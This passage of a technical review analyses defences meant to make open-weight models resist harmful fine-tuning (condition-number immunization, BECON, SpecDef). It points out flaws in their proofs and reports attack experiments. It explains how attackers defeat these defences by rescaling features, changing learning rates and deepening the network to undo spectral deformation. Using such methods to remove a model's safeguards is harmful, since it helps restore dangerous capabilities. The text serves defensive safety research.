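where $K_H$ describes how much the harmful inputs vary in each direction. The loss is quadratic in $w$, so the Hessian stays the same throughout the attack, which is not true of a deep network whose weights all change. Write $H_P(\theta)$ and $K_P$ for the same matrices on the harmless task that the defender wants to protect. Zheng and colleagues count a model as immunized if it meets three conditions:

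- $\kappa(H_H(\theta))$ is much larger than $\kappa(K_H)$, so harmful probing is harder through the released features than on the raw inputs.
- $\kappa(H_P(\theta))$ is no larger than $\kappa(K_P)$, so harmless probing is no harder than on the raw inputs.
- The lowest loss that the model can reach on the harmless task stays about the same.

The last condition holds automatically in the linear case if $\theta$ is invertible, because the layer on top can undo whatever $\theta$ does.

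A small example shows when the other two are compatible. Suppose each input has two features. The harmless inputs vary ten times as much in the first feature as in the second, and the harmful inputs do the opposite, so that $K_P = \mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.01)$ and $K_H = \mathrm{diag}(0.01,\ 1)$. Both have a condition number of 100. If the defender releases $\theta = \mathrm{diag}(1,\ 10)$, the harmless Hessian becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1,\ 1)$ and the harmful one $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\ 100)$. The condition number falls to 1 for the harmless task and rises to 10,000 for the harmful one. But if the harmful inputs varied in the same way as the harmless ones, the two Hessians would be identical, and $\theta$ would make both tasks easy.

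The scope for immunization therefore depends on the angle between the directions in which the two datasets vary most. Zheng and colleagues derive this dependence from a formula for the singular values of the Hessian, but the formula actually gives the Hessian's diagonal entries in a particular set of axes. These equal the singular values only if the singular vectors of $\theta$ line up with those of $K_H$. For example, if $\theta$ is the identity matrix, any perpendicular pair can serve as its singular vectors. With $K_H = \mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.0001)$ and a pair at 45 degrees to the axes, the formula gives two equal values and therefore a condition number of 1, but the true condition number is 10,000. The angle still matters, as the two-feature example shows without using the formula.

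The targets $Y$ do not appear in the Hessian, so a harmful task and a harmless one that differ only in their target answers have the same condition number $\kappa$, whatever the defender does to $\theta$. In this setting, a defender cannot raise $\kappa$ for bad answers to a set of questions without also raising it for good answers to the same questions.

### Raising one condition number and lowering the other

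Zheng and colleagues train $\theta$ with two penalties added to the ordinary loss on the harmless task. For a Hessian with singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$, all above zero, the penalty applied to the harmless task is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}} = \frac{1}{2}\sigma_{\max}^2 - \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

This is half the gap between the largest squared singular value and the average one, so it is zero when they are all equal. (Nenov, Haider and Balazs had proposed it in 2024 for making training more stable.) The penalty for the harmful task is new:

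$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}} = \left(\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}^2\right)^{-1}$$

It gets smaller as the smallest singular value drops further below the rest. A defender could also inflate the largest singular values of the weight matrices, an approach whose limits Rosati and colleagues have studied.

The paper's main theorems concern single training steps. If one singular value is strictly the smallest, a short enough step on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ alone raises the harmful condition number. If one is strictly the largest, a short enough step on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ alone lowers the harmless one. (Before each step, the method multiplies the gradient of the penalty by the inverse of $K_H$ or $K_P$.)

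The theorems do not quantify either change. In practice the defender also trains on both penalties and the ordinary loss at once, and a step that raises $\kappa$ for the harmful task may raise it for the harmless one too. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not both hold when the penalties are used together, and that keeping the balance depends on well-chosen settings. The theorems cover the defender's training before release and do not estimate how many steps an attacker needs.

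The experiments start with linear models. On a table of house sales with 79 inputs per house, the harmless task was to predict the lot area and the harmful one was to predict the sale price, using houses from different planning zones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, recognizing one digit was the harmful task and recognizing another was the harmless one, which makes 90 ordered pairs. Later experiments applied the method to ResNet18, a convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer, both already trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large photo collection. The harmful tasks here were to identify car models and to identify the country where a photo was taken. Immunization changed only the last two blocks of ResNet18 and the last block of ViT.

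| Model and harmful task | Harmful κ multiplied by | Harmless κ multiplied by | Ratio of the two | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 | |
| Linear, MNIST | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70 | |
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

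The linear rows compare the released features with raw inputs, and the other rows compare the immunized network with the original. The ratios are averages over runs, so they don't always equal the quotient of the two columns before them.

Zheng and colleagues use the ratio as their measure of success, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. On house prices, a factor of about 19 comes from making the harmful task worse conditioned. Another factor of 19 comes from making the harmless task better conditioned than it was on the raw inputs, which does not hinder the attacker. One of their comparison methods scored 93 although it raised the harmful task's condition number by only 50%. The first column is more relevant, and its values for the deep networks range from 2.4 to 20.9. Even if the number of steps grew in proportion to $\kappa$, an attacker who wanted ResNet18 to recognize cars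 would need only 2.4 times as many.

The figures for deep networks are also rough estimates. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues calculated $\kappa$ on 20 random groups of 100 images and averaged the results. ResNet18 produces 512 features, but 100 images can vary in at most 100 directions, so each estimate leaves out at least 412 directions in which a larger training set could vary.

More direct evidence comes from training a linear layer on the car images by gradient descent. Test accuracy was lowest with the immunized version of each network. This is consistent with slower learning, but immunization might also have made the features less useful for recognizing cars, particularly in ResNet18, which lost nearly six points on ImageNet.

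### Why a large condition number does not make an attack slow

The link between $\kappa$ and the speed of the attack rests on a textbook result. If the curvature is positive everywhere, gradient descent at a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$ satisfies

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting of the weights. Like most such results, this one bounds the hitting time from above, so it is not a certificate. A larger $\kappa$ weakens the attacker's guarantee of progress, but an attacker with a weak guarantee may still succeed quickly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes the same objection and describes a large $\kappa$ as necessary for slow training but not sufficient.

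A loss with two variables is enough to show the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + \frac{y^2}{10{,}000}\right)$$

The loss $\frac{1}{2}(x^2 + 0.0001y^2)$ has curvatures 1 and 0.0001, so its condition number $\kappa$ is 10,000. From $(1, 1)$, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 takes $x$ to 0 and $y$ to 0.9999. This cuts the loss by 99.99%, from 0.50005 to about 0.00005. Shrinking $y$ tenfold would take about 23,000 steps, as the condition number suggests, but an attacker has no reason to do so because $y$ contributes so little to the loss.

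Progress looks very different when measured by distance to the best weights, which Zheng and colleagues plot for their house-price model. The first step halves the squared distance, which then barely changes for thousands of steps. On such a plot, the attack would seem to have stalled even though almost all of the loss was gone.

If the attack starts from $(1, 100)$ instead, half of the initial loss comes from $y$, and the attack is slow, taking about 8,000 steps at the same learning rate to cut the loss to a tenth. The condition number is 10,000 in both cases, but the share of the loss that lies along the flat direction differs. In a linear probe, this share depends on the targets $Y$, which do not affect $\kappa$.

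A defender who could establish that share would have a real lower bound, at least for gradient descent on a quadratic loss at one fixed learning rate. Suppose the flattest direction accounts for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}}$ of the starting loss, the minimum is zero, and the threshold $\epsilon$ is lower than $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}}$. The learning rate cannot exceed $2/h_{\max}$ without the steepest direction diverging, so for large $\kappa$

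$$\tau^\epsilon \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\kappa}{4}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}}}{\epsilon}$$

With a starting point of $(1, 100)$ and a threshold of 0.1, this gives about 4,000 steps. The condition number matters here only in combination with a fact about the attacker's data that the defender would have to guess.

The bound also fails if the attacker varies the learning rate. One step at a rate of 1 sets $x$ to zero, and a second at a rate of 10,000 sets $y$ to zero, so two steps reach the minimum from either starting point. The conjugate gradient method, a standard algorithm that chooses its steps as it runs, solves any quadratic problem with $d$ variables in at most $d$ steps, ignoring rounding errors. The house-price task therefore needs at most 79 steps per target, however large $\kappa$ is.

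The attacker can also rescale the problem. Replacing $y$ by $z = y/100$ turns the loss into $\frac{1}{2}(x^2 + z^2)$, which has a condition number of 1, so a single step at a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum. Common optimizers do something like this automatically. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its first step from $(1,1)$ moves $x$ and $y$ almost equally far although their gradients differ by a factor of 10,000. But because Adam scales each weight separately, it helps less when the flat directions are mixtures of many weights.

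For a linear probe with squared loss, the attacker doesn't need gradient descent at all, because the best layer has a formula:

$$w^* = (\theta^\top K_H\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top X_H^\top Y$$

With 79 inputs, a laptop can evaluate this in well under a second. The linear attacker can also ignore $\theta$ and train on the raw inputs, which is the definition's own baseline. An immunized linear model therefore does not increase the minimum resources an attack requires.

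With a deep network, the attacker does want the features, because they are much more useful than raw pixels. But someone training a linear layer on ResNet18 can compute the 512 features of every image once and then rescale them so that they vary equally in all directions. This brings the condition number to 1 and takes only one pass over the data and some arithmetic on a 512 by 512 matrix. It would fail only for directions in which the features vary so little that rounding errors have already obscured the variation.

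### A lower bound that includes the gradient

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* attempts to repair the argument with a bound in the right direction. It assumes that the curvature lies between two positive numbers, $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, at every setting of the weights, and that the attacker uses gradient descent on the whole dataset. If $\kappa$ is above 2 and the learning rate is between $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ and $2/\sigma_{\max}$, then

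$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; \left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t+1)}\!\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big) \;-\; c\sum_{i=0}^{t}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t-i)}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $c = \left(\eta - \frac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$. The right-hand side is large when $\kappa$ is large and the gradients along the attacker's path are small. A second version covers lower learning rates. The paper concludes that a defender should aim for both, and calls a region of small harmful gradients a plateau.

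The published formula is false because it starts the sum at $i=1$, which leaves out the gradient of the first step. In the two-variable example starting from $(1,1)$, it gives a lower bound of 0.4999 on the loss after one step, but the actual loss is 0.00005. The proof works if the sum starts at $i=0$, as above. The bound is then about $-0.5$, which is true but useless because this loss can never be negative. The condition number of 10,000 does not make the bound useful, because the gradient in the $x$ direction is large.

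The bound becomes informative if the model starts on a plateau. At $(0, 100)$, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is only 0.01. With a learning rate of 1, the corrected formula gives a lower bound of about 2,500 steps before the loss falls to 0.1, and the actual number is about 8,000.

Most of that shortfall comes from the way $\kappa$ enters the proof. The proof starts from a simpler inequality, that one step lowers the loss by at most $\eta\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$, which holds for any convex loss and does not involve $\kappa$. It then weakens this inequality to bring $\kappa$ into the formula. Summing the simpler inequality over the same 8,000 steps gives almost exactly the right answer, so this attack is slow because the gradients are small. A large $\kappa$ allows small gradients while the loss is still high, but does not guarantee them. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss can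 exceed its minimum by at most $\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2/(2\sigma_{\min})$, so the gradient can be small while the loss is well above its minimum only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is very small.

Both inequalities use the gradient at every step of the attack, and a defender can measure it only at release. If the assumption of positive curvature held, that would be enough. On a convex loss, gradient descent with a learning rate below $2/\sigma_{\max}$ never makes the gradient longer, so the gradient at release limits all the later ones. With the minimum at zero, this gives

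$$\tau^\epsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \epsilon}{\eta\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\rVert^2}$$

which is 4,000 steps for the start at $(0,100)$ and a threshold of 0.1. For convex losses and plain gradient descent with a capped learning rate, this is a genuine certificate, and the defender can calculate it from the released model and the harmful data.

Deep networks do not satisfy the assumption. Some changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged, and these alone create directions of zero curvature, so the exact condition number of the full Hessian is infinite for both defended and undefended models. The gradient can also grow after the attack begins, which is a more serious problem for a defender.

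The model from the first section multiplies its input by $ab$, and the attacker's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$. If the model is released at $a = b = 0.01$, the gradient there is only 0.014. At a learning rate of 0.1, the last formula gives about 25,000 steps before the loss falls to 1% of its starting value, but gradient descent takes only 59. Each early step increases the two weights by about a tenth, and the gradient grows almost fortyfold before it shrinks again near the solution. The formula fails because this loss curves downwards in one direction at the point of release. If a defender has checked a plateau only around the released weights, the loss could curve downwards in the same way anywhere along the plateau's edge.

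### What BECON does to a language model

BECON, the training method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tries to build a plateau around a model that refuses harmful requests. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2 - \lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the model to refuse. For the plateau term, the method takes a trial step of length $\rho$ down the harmful loss and penalizes the resulting decrease, with extra weight on the examples whose loss changed most. For a short step, this decrease is about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient of the harmful loss, so the penalty favours small gradients.

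The last two terms are meant to raise the condition number. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and calculates the gradient $g_k$ of each. It uses the squared length of the longest gradient to estimate the largest curvature, and the squared length of the shortest to estimate the smallest. The default batch of 16, split into groups of four, gives only four gradients, so the method estimates the range of curvature over millions of trainable weights from at most four directions. The paper measured the curvature of one LoRA matrix in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and found that the smallest singular value fell and the largest rose, as intended.

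The last term and the plateau term also partly conflict. In theory, the curvature estimate should use gradients on answers sampled from the model's own predictions, but the implementation uses the harmful answers in the dataset. The last term therefore lengthens the harmful gradient of one group, while the plateau term shortens the harmful gradient overall. The plateau term has 50 times the weight by default.

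The paper tests the parts separately in a setting where a company fine-tunes the model on a customer's 1,000 examples, of which 20% are harmful and the rest are school mathematics problems. A moderation model checks the fine-tuned model's answers to 699 malicious questions, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it flags. Without a defence, fine-tuning raised the score of Llama-2-7B to 23.9%. The condition-number terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. The condition-number terms alone helped much more when the harmless examples were film reviews, reducing the score from 36.3% to 12.5%. An adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' method to the same model gave scores of 27.8% with the mathematics problems and 38.6% with the film reviews, both slightly worse than no defence.

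For the open-weight case, the paper reports attacks that trained Llama-2-7B on only harmful examples, using LoRA and AdamW. The attacks varied first the number of epochs (passes through the attacker's data) and then the learning rate. The table includes Booster, an earlier defence with a very similar plateau term and no condition-number terms.

| Attack | BECON, harmful score | Booster, harmful score |
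|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs, learning rate 0.00001 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20 epochs, same rate | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| 50 epochs, same rate | 50.2% | 48.8% |
| 100 epochs, same rate | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| 5 epochs, learning rate 0.00005 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| 5 epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 epochs, learning rate 0.001 | 54.5% | 56.2% |

At the lowest learning rate in the table, BECON holds the score to 1% for five epochs, and an attacker using that rate would need more than 20 epochs to pass 30%. At five times that rate, the score passes 30% within five epochs, with no extra data or computation. The shortest attack in this family therefore takes less than a quarter of the training that the first few rows suggest. The paper describes this sensitivity to the learning rate as consistent with its theorem, in which the remaining loss shrinks with more steps and a higher learning rate.

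Booster does about as well as BECON throughout, so it is hard to attribute much protection against this attacker to the condition-number terms. The comparison also lacks the same attacks on an undefended Llama-2-7B, so we can't tell how many times more training an attacker needs because of BECON.

Most of these figures come from a single run. The paper repeated two of the attacks with three random seeds, and BECON's scores stayed within about three points of each other. RepNoise, another defence, scored between 9.6% and 46.2% in repeats of a single attack, so one run can be badly misleading for some methods.

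BECON also kept harmful scores below 6% against attacks that updated all the weights, but these attacks were small. They used 100 harmful examples for at most five epochs, or about 35 steps if the batch size was 16 as in the other experiments. The learning rate went no higher than 0.00001, and the harmful score was rising at the top of both the epoch and learning-rate ranges. A test on unlearning was also short, with 15 steps per pass through 60 examples. After a standard method had removed biology knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B, retraining on those examples brought accuracy on WMDP-Bio back to 63%. When the unlearning had included BECON's terms, accuracy after retraining was 36%.

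BECON left Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost unchanged at 45.1%. Its score fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC-Easy, which asks simple science questions, and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Harmless fine-tuning still mostly worked. The immunized model learned to sort news articles with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the original, but after training on school mathematics it solved 16.0% of the test problems, compared with 18.2% for the original.

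## Proofs that raise curvature, and the cost of undoing them

A plateau slows an attacker because the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati and colleagues instead make the loss so steep in a few directions that any learning rate high enough to teach the model something also ruins it. They then prove that an attacker who knows about the change can undo it, and measure what undoing it takes on a small model.

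Standard bounds on training time depend on the curvature and on how far the weights have to move. Raising the curvature looked more promising than increasing the distance. Pretrained weights already lie close to good settings for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase that distance by training the model away from harmful text had failed.

### Why steep curvature forces small steps

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges along the steepest axis if the learning rate exceeds $2/h_{\max}$. Suppose the loss is

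$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1{,}000{,}000\,x^2 + y^2\right)$$

and most of it comes from $y$. The rate has to stay below 0.000002, and at that rate it takes about 1.15 million steps to shrink $y$ tenfold. Without the $x$ term, a single step at a rate of 1 would bring $y$ to zero.

Very low learning rates can also fail, because a computer stores each weight to a limited number of digits and a small enough update leaves the weight unchanged. Rosati and colleagues say that many language models fail to learn at rates below $10^{-6}$, with either plain gradient descent or Adam. If a defender makes every higher rate unstable, the attacker has no working rate left.

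This floor partly reflects the length of the test runs. The relearning runs stopped after 510 steps, and those with learning rates below $10^{-6}$ had not reached the target by then. At $10^{-6}$, an undefended model needed only 120 steps. Adam moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a tenth of that rate might need about 1,200 steps, which is past the cut-off but still takes little compute. Rounding sets a firmer limit at much lower rates, though storing the weights at higher precision lowers that limit.

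The link between curvature and usable learning rates also appears in ordinary training. *Taming Curvature* (2026) describes controlling a transformer's curvature by gradually increasing its effective depth without changing its outputs. The method widened the range of stable learning rates and reduced sudden jumps in the loss.

### From one weight matrix to the Hessian

The Hessian is too large to compute, so Rosati and colleagues control it through the singular values of individual weight matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it stretches any input direction.

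A model that multiplies its input $x$ by three weights in turn, $a$, $b$ and $c$, has the output $f = c\,b\,a\,x$. The second derivative of $f$ with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $bx$. If $b$ is a million and $x$ is 1, this entry of the Hessian is a million, so the Hessian's largest singular value is at least a million.

In a deep network, matrices take the place of the three numbers. Some block of the Hessian is then a product $ABC$, where $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. The main theorem amounts to

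$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; q\,\sigma_1(B), \qquad q = s_A\,s_C\,\cos\varphi\,\cos\psi$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is a matrix's largest singular value, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$. The cosines measure how closely the directions $B$ stretches most align with those $A$ and $C$ pass on. If the directions are perpendicular, a cosine is zero and the bound is useless. Otherwise, multiplying $\sigma_1(B)$ by a million without changing $A$, $C$ or the directions also multiplies the bound by a million.

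Rosati and colleagues checked the theorem on networks with 4×4 matrices, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. As they raised one singular value from 1 to 5,000, the Hessian's largest singular value rose from an average of 1.5 to 3,518 in a three-layer network, where the bound averaged 1,470. In a single attention layer, it rose from 2.5 to 7,624. They cannot compute the whole Hessian of a full-size transformer, so they rely on training experiments for those models.

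### Raising curvature without changing the outputs

Because enlarging $b$ alone would change the model's output, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) enlarges $b$ and inserts a new layer, $d$, that shrinks the result by the same factor. The small model's output becomes $f = c\,d\,b\,a\,x$. If $a$, $c$, $x$ and the original $b$ are all 1, a multiplier of a million makes $b$ a million and $d$ a millionth, and the output is still 1. But the second derivative with respect to $a$ and $d$ is now a million. If one Adam step moves $d$ by a millionth, the output doubles or drops to zero.

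On a real model, SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and places a compensating matrix beside each one. Doing this to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B takes under 15 seconds.

The published proof applies the theorem to the wrong pair of layers, those that correspond to $a$ and $c$. Their second derivative is $d\,b\,x$, in which the two changes cancel, so it stays at 1. The paper's numerical checks use the right pair, for which the claim holds. The distinction matters because it shows which weights make the loss steeper. If an attacker leaves an enlarged matrix and its compensating matrix fixed, the loss as a function of all the other weights does not change, so linear probing is unaffected.

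The theorem covers the curvature of the network, not of the loss. The loss's Hessian has one term from the network's curvature and a second that depends on how strongly the output responds to each weight. Rosati and colleagues assume that the second term is comparatively small, as they expect while the model still fits the harmful data badly. In the small example, the second term helps the defender, because with a squared-error loss the curvature along $d$ is a million squared whether or not the model already fits the data.

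### Steps that suffice and steps that an attack needs

Two textbook results connect curvature to training time. Let $L$ be a limit on the curvature everywhere and $D$ the distance from the released weights to the point that training approaches. One result concerns plain gradient descent until the gradient is shorter than $\epsilon$. The other concerns Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, until a convex loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. Rosati and colleagues give the numbers of steps as

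$$k \ge \frac{L^2D^2}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

They call both of these lower bounds, but each is a number of steps that is enough in the worst case. The first formula is derived from the fact that a step at a learning rate of $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least $\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2/(2L)$. Adding up these guaranteed decreases shows that the stated number of steps is enough. The derivation doesn't show that fewer steps would fail.

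A single weight $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000\,\theta^2)$, starting from $\theta = 1$, shows the difference. One gradient step with a learning rate of one millionth reaches the minimum exactly, but the first formula gives a trillion steps for $\epsilon = 1$. The second formula gives about 14,000 steps for $\epsilon = 0.01$, although Nesterov's method also reaches the minimum in one step.

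On some specially constructed loss functions, no method that uses only gradients can do much better than Nesterov's, but the paper doesn't show that harmful fine-tuning of a language model resembles them. A larger singular value raises $L$, which raises the number of steps after which success is guaranteed, but an attack could succeed sooner. The argument therefore gives no minimum number of steps for an attack, and SpecDef has no certificate.

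SpecDef lowers the highest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss. Whether this slows the attack depends on how much of the harmful loss lies along the flatter directions, as with the condition number, and on whether the attacker uses a fixed learning rate.

The analysis of Newton's method has the same weakness. Rosati and colleagues replace $L$ with $L_2$, a limit on how fast the curvature changes, and again derive a sufficient number of steps but call it a lower bound. Raising $L_2$ mainly shrinks the region around the solution in which their theorem guarantees fast progress. An attacker who starts outside that region loses the guarantee but may still succeed.

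### What happened in the tests

SpecDef has no certificate, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and enlarged 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. In one attack, an unlearning method called ELM first removed the model's biology knowledge, and the attacker then retrained the model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions. The attack succeeded if accuracy on 255 other questions passed 60%. The other attack trained the model on harmful answers from a dataset called BeaverTails, and succeeded once a classifier flagged more than 60% of the model's replies.

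A run also stopped if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. Rosati and colleagues call this outcome divergence and count it as a success for the defender. They checked every ten steps and repeated each attack with three random seeds.

| Learning rate | Relearning, steps without SpecDef | Relearning, α = 10,000 | Harmful answers, steps without SpecDef | Harmful answers, α = 10,000 |
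|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 | all runs diverged | 293 | some diverged |
| 0.000005 | 33 | all runs diverged | 96 | some diverged |
| 0.000008 | 26 | all runs diverged | 76 | some diverged |
| 0.00001 | 26 | all runs diverged | 63 | some diverged |
| 0.00003 | 33 | all runs diverged | 40 | all runs diverged |

SpecDef stopped relearning at every rate tested, usually by the first check. The results for harmful answers are weaker than the paper suggests, because it counts a cell as a successful defence even if only one of the three runs diverged. In four of the five rows, at least one run ended within about 20 steps without doubling its perplexity. It had plenty of data left, so it must have passed the harmfulness threshold. These runs succeeded faster than the attack on the unmodified model. In the fifth row, with a multiplier of a million, every run diverged.

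The choice of layers explains part of this. In new runs with different random layers, a multiplier of 10,000 on five layers made every run diverge. Enlarging the matrix that combines attention outputs worked at all three depths tested, but enlarging one of the matrices in the later feed-forward layers had almost no effect. Small multipliers can also help the attacker, because they make the gradients larger without making training unstable.

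On GPT-OSS-20B, a LoRA attack needed between 193 and 580 steps without SpecDef. With SpecDef, a multiplier of 1,000 did not stop the attack at the lower learning rates, but a multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge.

For images, Rosati and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion from which an earlier method had erased nudity. After a LoRA attack, a detector found 311 instances of nudity in the test images. Another defence, IMMA, reduced this to 128. SpecDef reduced it to zero, but only when it altered at least 25 of 48 attention matrices with a multiplier of 10,000, or all 48 with a multiplier of 1,000. With five matrices and a multiplier of 10,000, the count was still 271.

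In a test on relearning Van Gogh's style, the multiplier's effect depended heavily on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000 on all 48 matrices, the attacked model produced only black images at a rate of $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$, its pictures came about as close to the reference paintings as those of an undefended model after an attack. A multiplier of a million kept a clear gap between the defended and undefended models at both of those rates. This fits the theory that a lower learning rate tolerates more curvature, so a multiplier that works at one rate may fail at a lower one.

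The paper also tests optimizers that adjust for curvature, again on relearning with Llama-3.1-8B. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the Hessian's diagonal, which is the curvature along each weight. Muon keeps the directions of each matrix's update but makes its singular values equal. Sophia failed at a multiplier of 1,000 and AdaHessian at 10,000. Muon succeeded at 1,000, and at its highest learning rate needed 140 steps on average, compared with 316 without SpecDef. All of Muon's runs diverged at 100,000.

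To find out why, Rosati and colleagues trained a tiny network to separate two interlocking spirals of points and computed its full Hessian. Most of the added curvature was off the diagonal, between weights in different layers, so methods that treat each weight or layer separately miss it. SpecDef reduced accuracy with KFAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer, from 84% to 62%. Newton's method reached only about 62% with or without SpecDef, so its result means little.

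SpecDef barely affects ordinary use. With multipliers of up to a billion, the model's score changed by no more than one point on any of four general benchmarks. However, the inserted layers make the model larger, and altering every layer can roughly double its size.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition from the first section. The enlarged singular values are in the weights whatever data the user trains on, so a hospital adapting the model to its own records would see the same collapse as someone training it on harmful answers. By contrast, the BECON models in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* could still learn most harmless tasks.

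### Why any such change can be undone

Rosati and colleagues also prove two limits on their own approach. The first is that a defender can raise the largest curvature beyond any given bound only by using the weight matrices. A network's curvature depends on its inputs, its activation functions (the fixed nonlinear functions between layers) and its weights. Inputs have a maximum size, because pixel values and word embeddings do. Common activation functions have slopes of at most about 1, and the theorem assumes that their second derivatives are no larger.

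The attacker can edit those matrices too. If $M$ is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, the other theorem shows that making the network about $k$ times deeper is enough to reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

with the outputs unchanged. The idea is that $k$ moderate stretches in a row can do the work of one enormous stretch. A stretch of a million is the same as two successive stretches of a thousand, or three of a hundred. No single layer is then steep enough to force the learning rate down. The number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to $k$.

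| Size of network | Largest singular value if M = 10^6 | If M = 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 3 times | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 times | 32 | 178 |
| 6 times | 10 | 32 |
| 9 times | 4.6 | 10 |

To bring the largest singular value down to $r$, the most the attacker can tolerate, the attacker needs a network $\log M/\log r$ times the original size. If $r$ is 10, the network must be six times the size when $M$ is a million and nine times when $M$ is a billion, so a thousandfold increase in $M$ makes the attacker's network half as large again.

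An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with one altered layer matches this well. To make relearning work again, the attacker needed one extra layer for a multiplier of 100,000, two for a million and three for a billion. By the formula, the largest remaining multipliers were then about 316, 100 and 178. With one fewer extra layer, the attack failed in the million and billion cases, where the largest remaining multiplier would have been 1,000. So the largest multiplier in a single layer that still allows relearning seems to be between 316 and 1,000.

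Rosati and colleagues conclude that this attack works against any method that makes harmful training converge slowly. Their theorems support something narrower, because they cover only defences that raise the largest curvature without limit. A plateau works through small gradients instead, and the deep stacks of thin layers that Sakamoto and colleagues use make each step more expensive without requiring more of them. Rosati and colleagues also looked at the weights of earlier defended models and found singular values much like those of the original model, so the theorems don't rule out those defences either. (They do break them in other ways.)

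### The measured price

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct. Ten steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the unprotected model's safeguard and raise its harmfulness above 70%. SpecDef increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters, and the attacker then had to enlarge it further.

| Multiplier | Enlargement needed to undo SpecDef |
|---|---|
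| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

The last of these increased the model from 876 million parameters to 4.99 billion. That is a factor of only 5.7, because the tenfold figure leaves out some layers. Memory use rose by the same factor, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

These sizes grow faster than the simple formula predicts. If the model could tolerate the same singular value in each case, going from 100,000 to 10 million would have raised the enlargement from 4 to 5.6, not to 10. If the trend continued, the defender would do better than the formula suggests, though these are only three measurements on one small model. When every layer is altered, the stretches multiply together, so each has to be smaller, and smaller still as layers are added.

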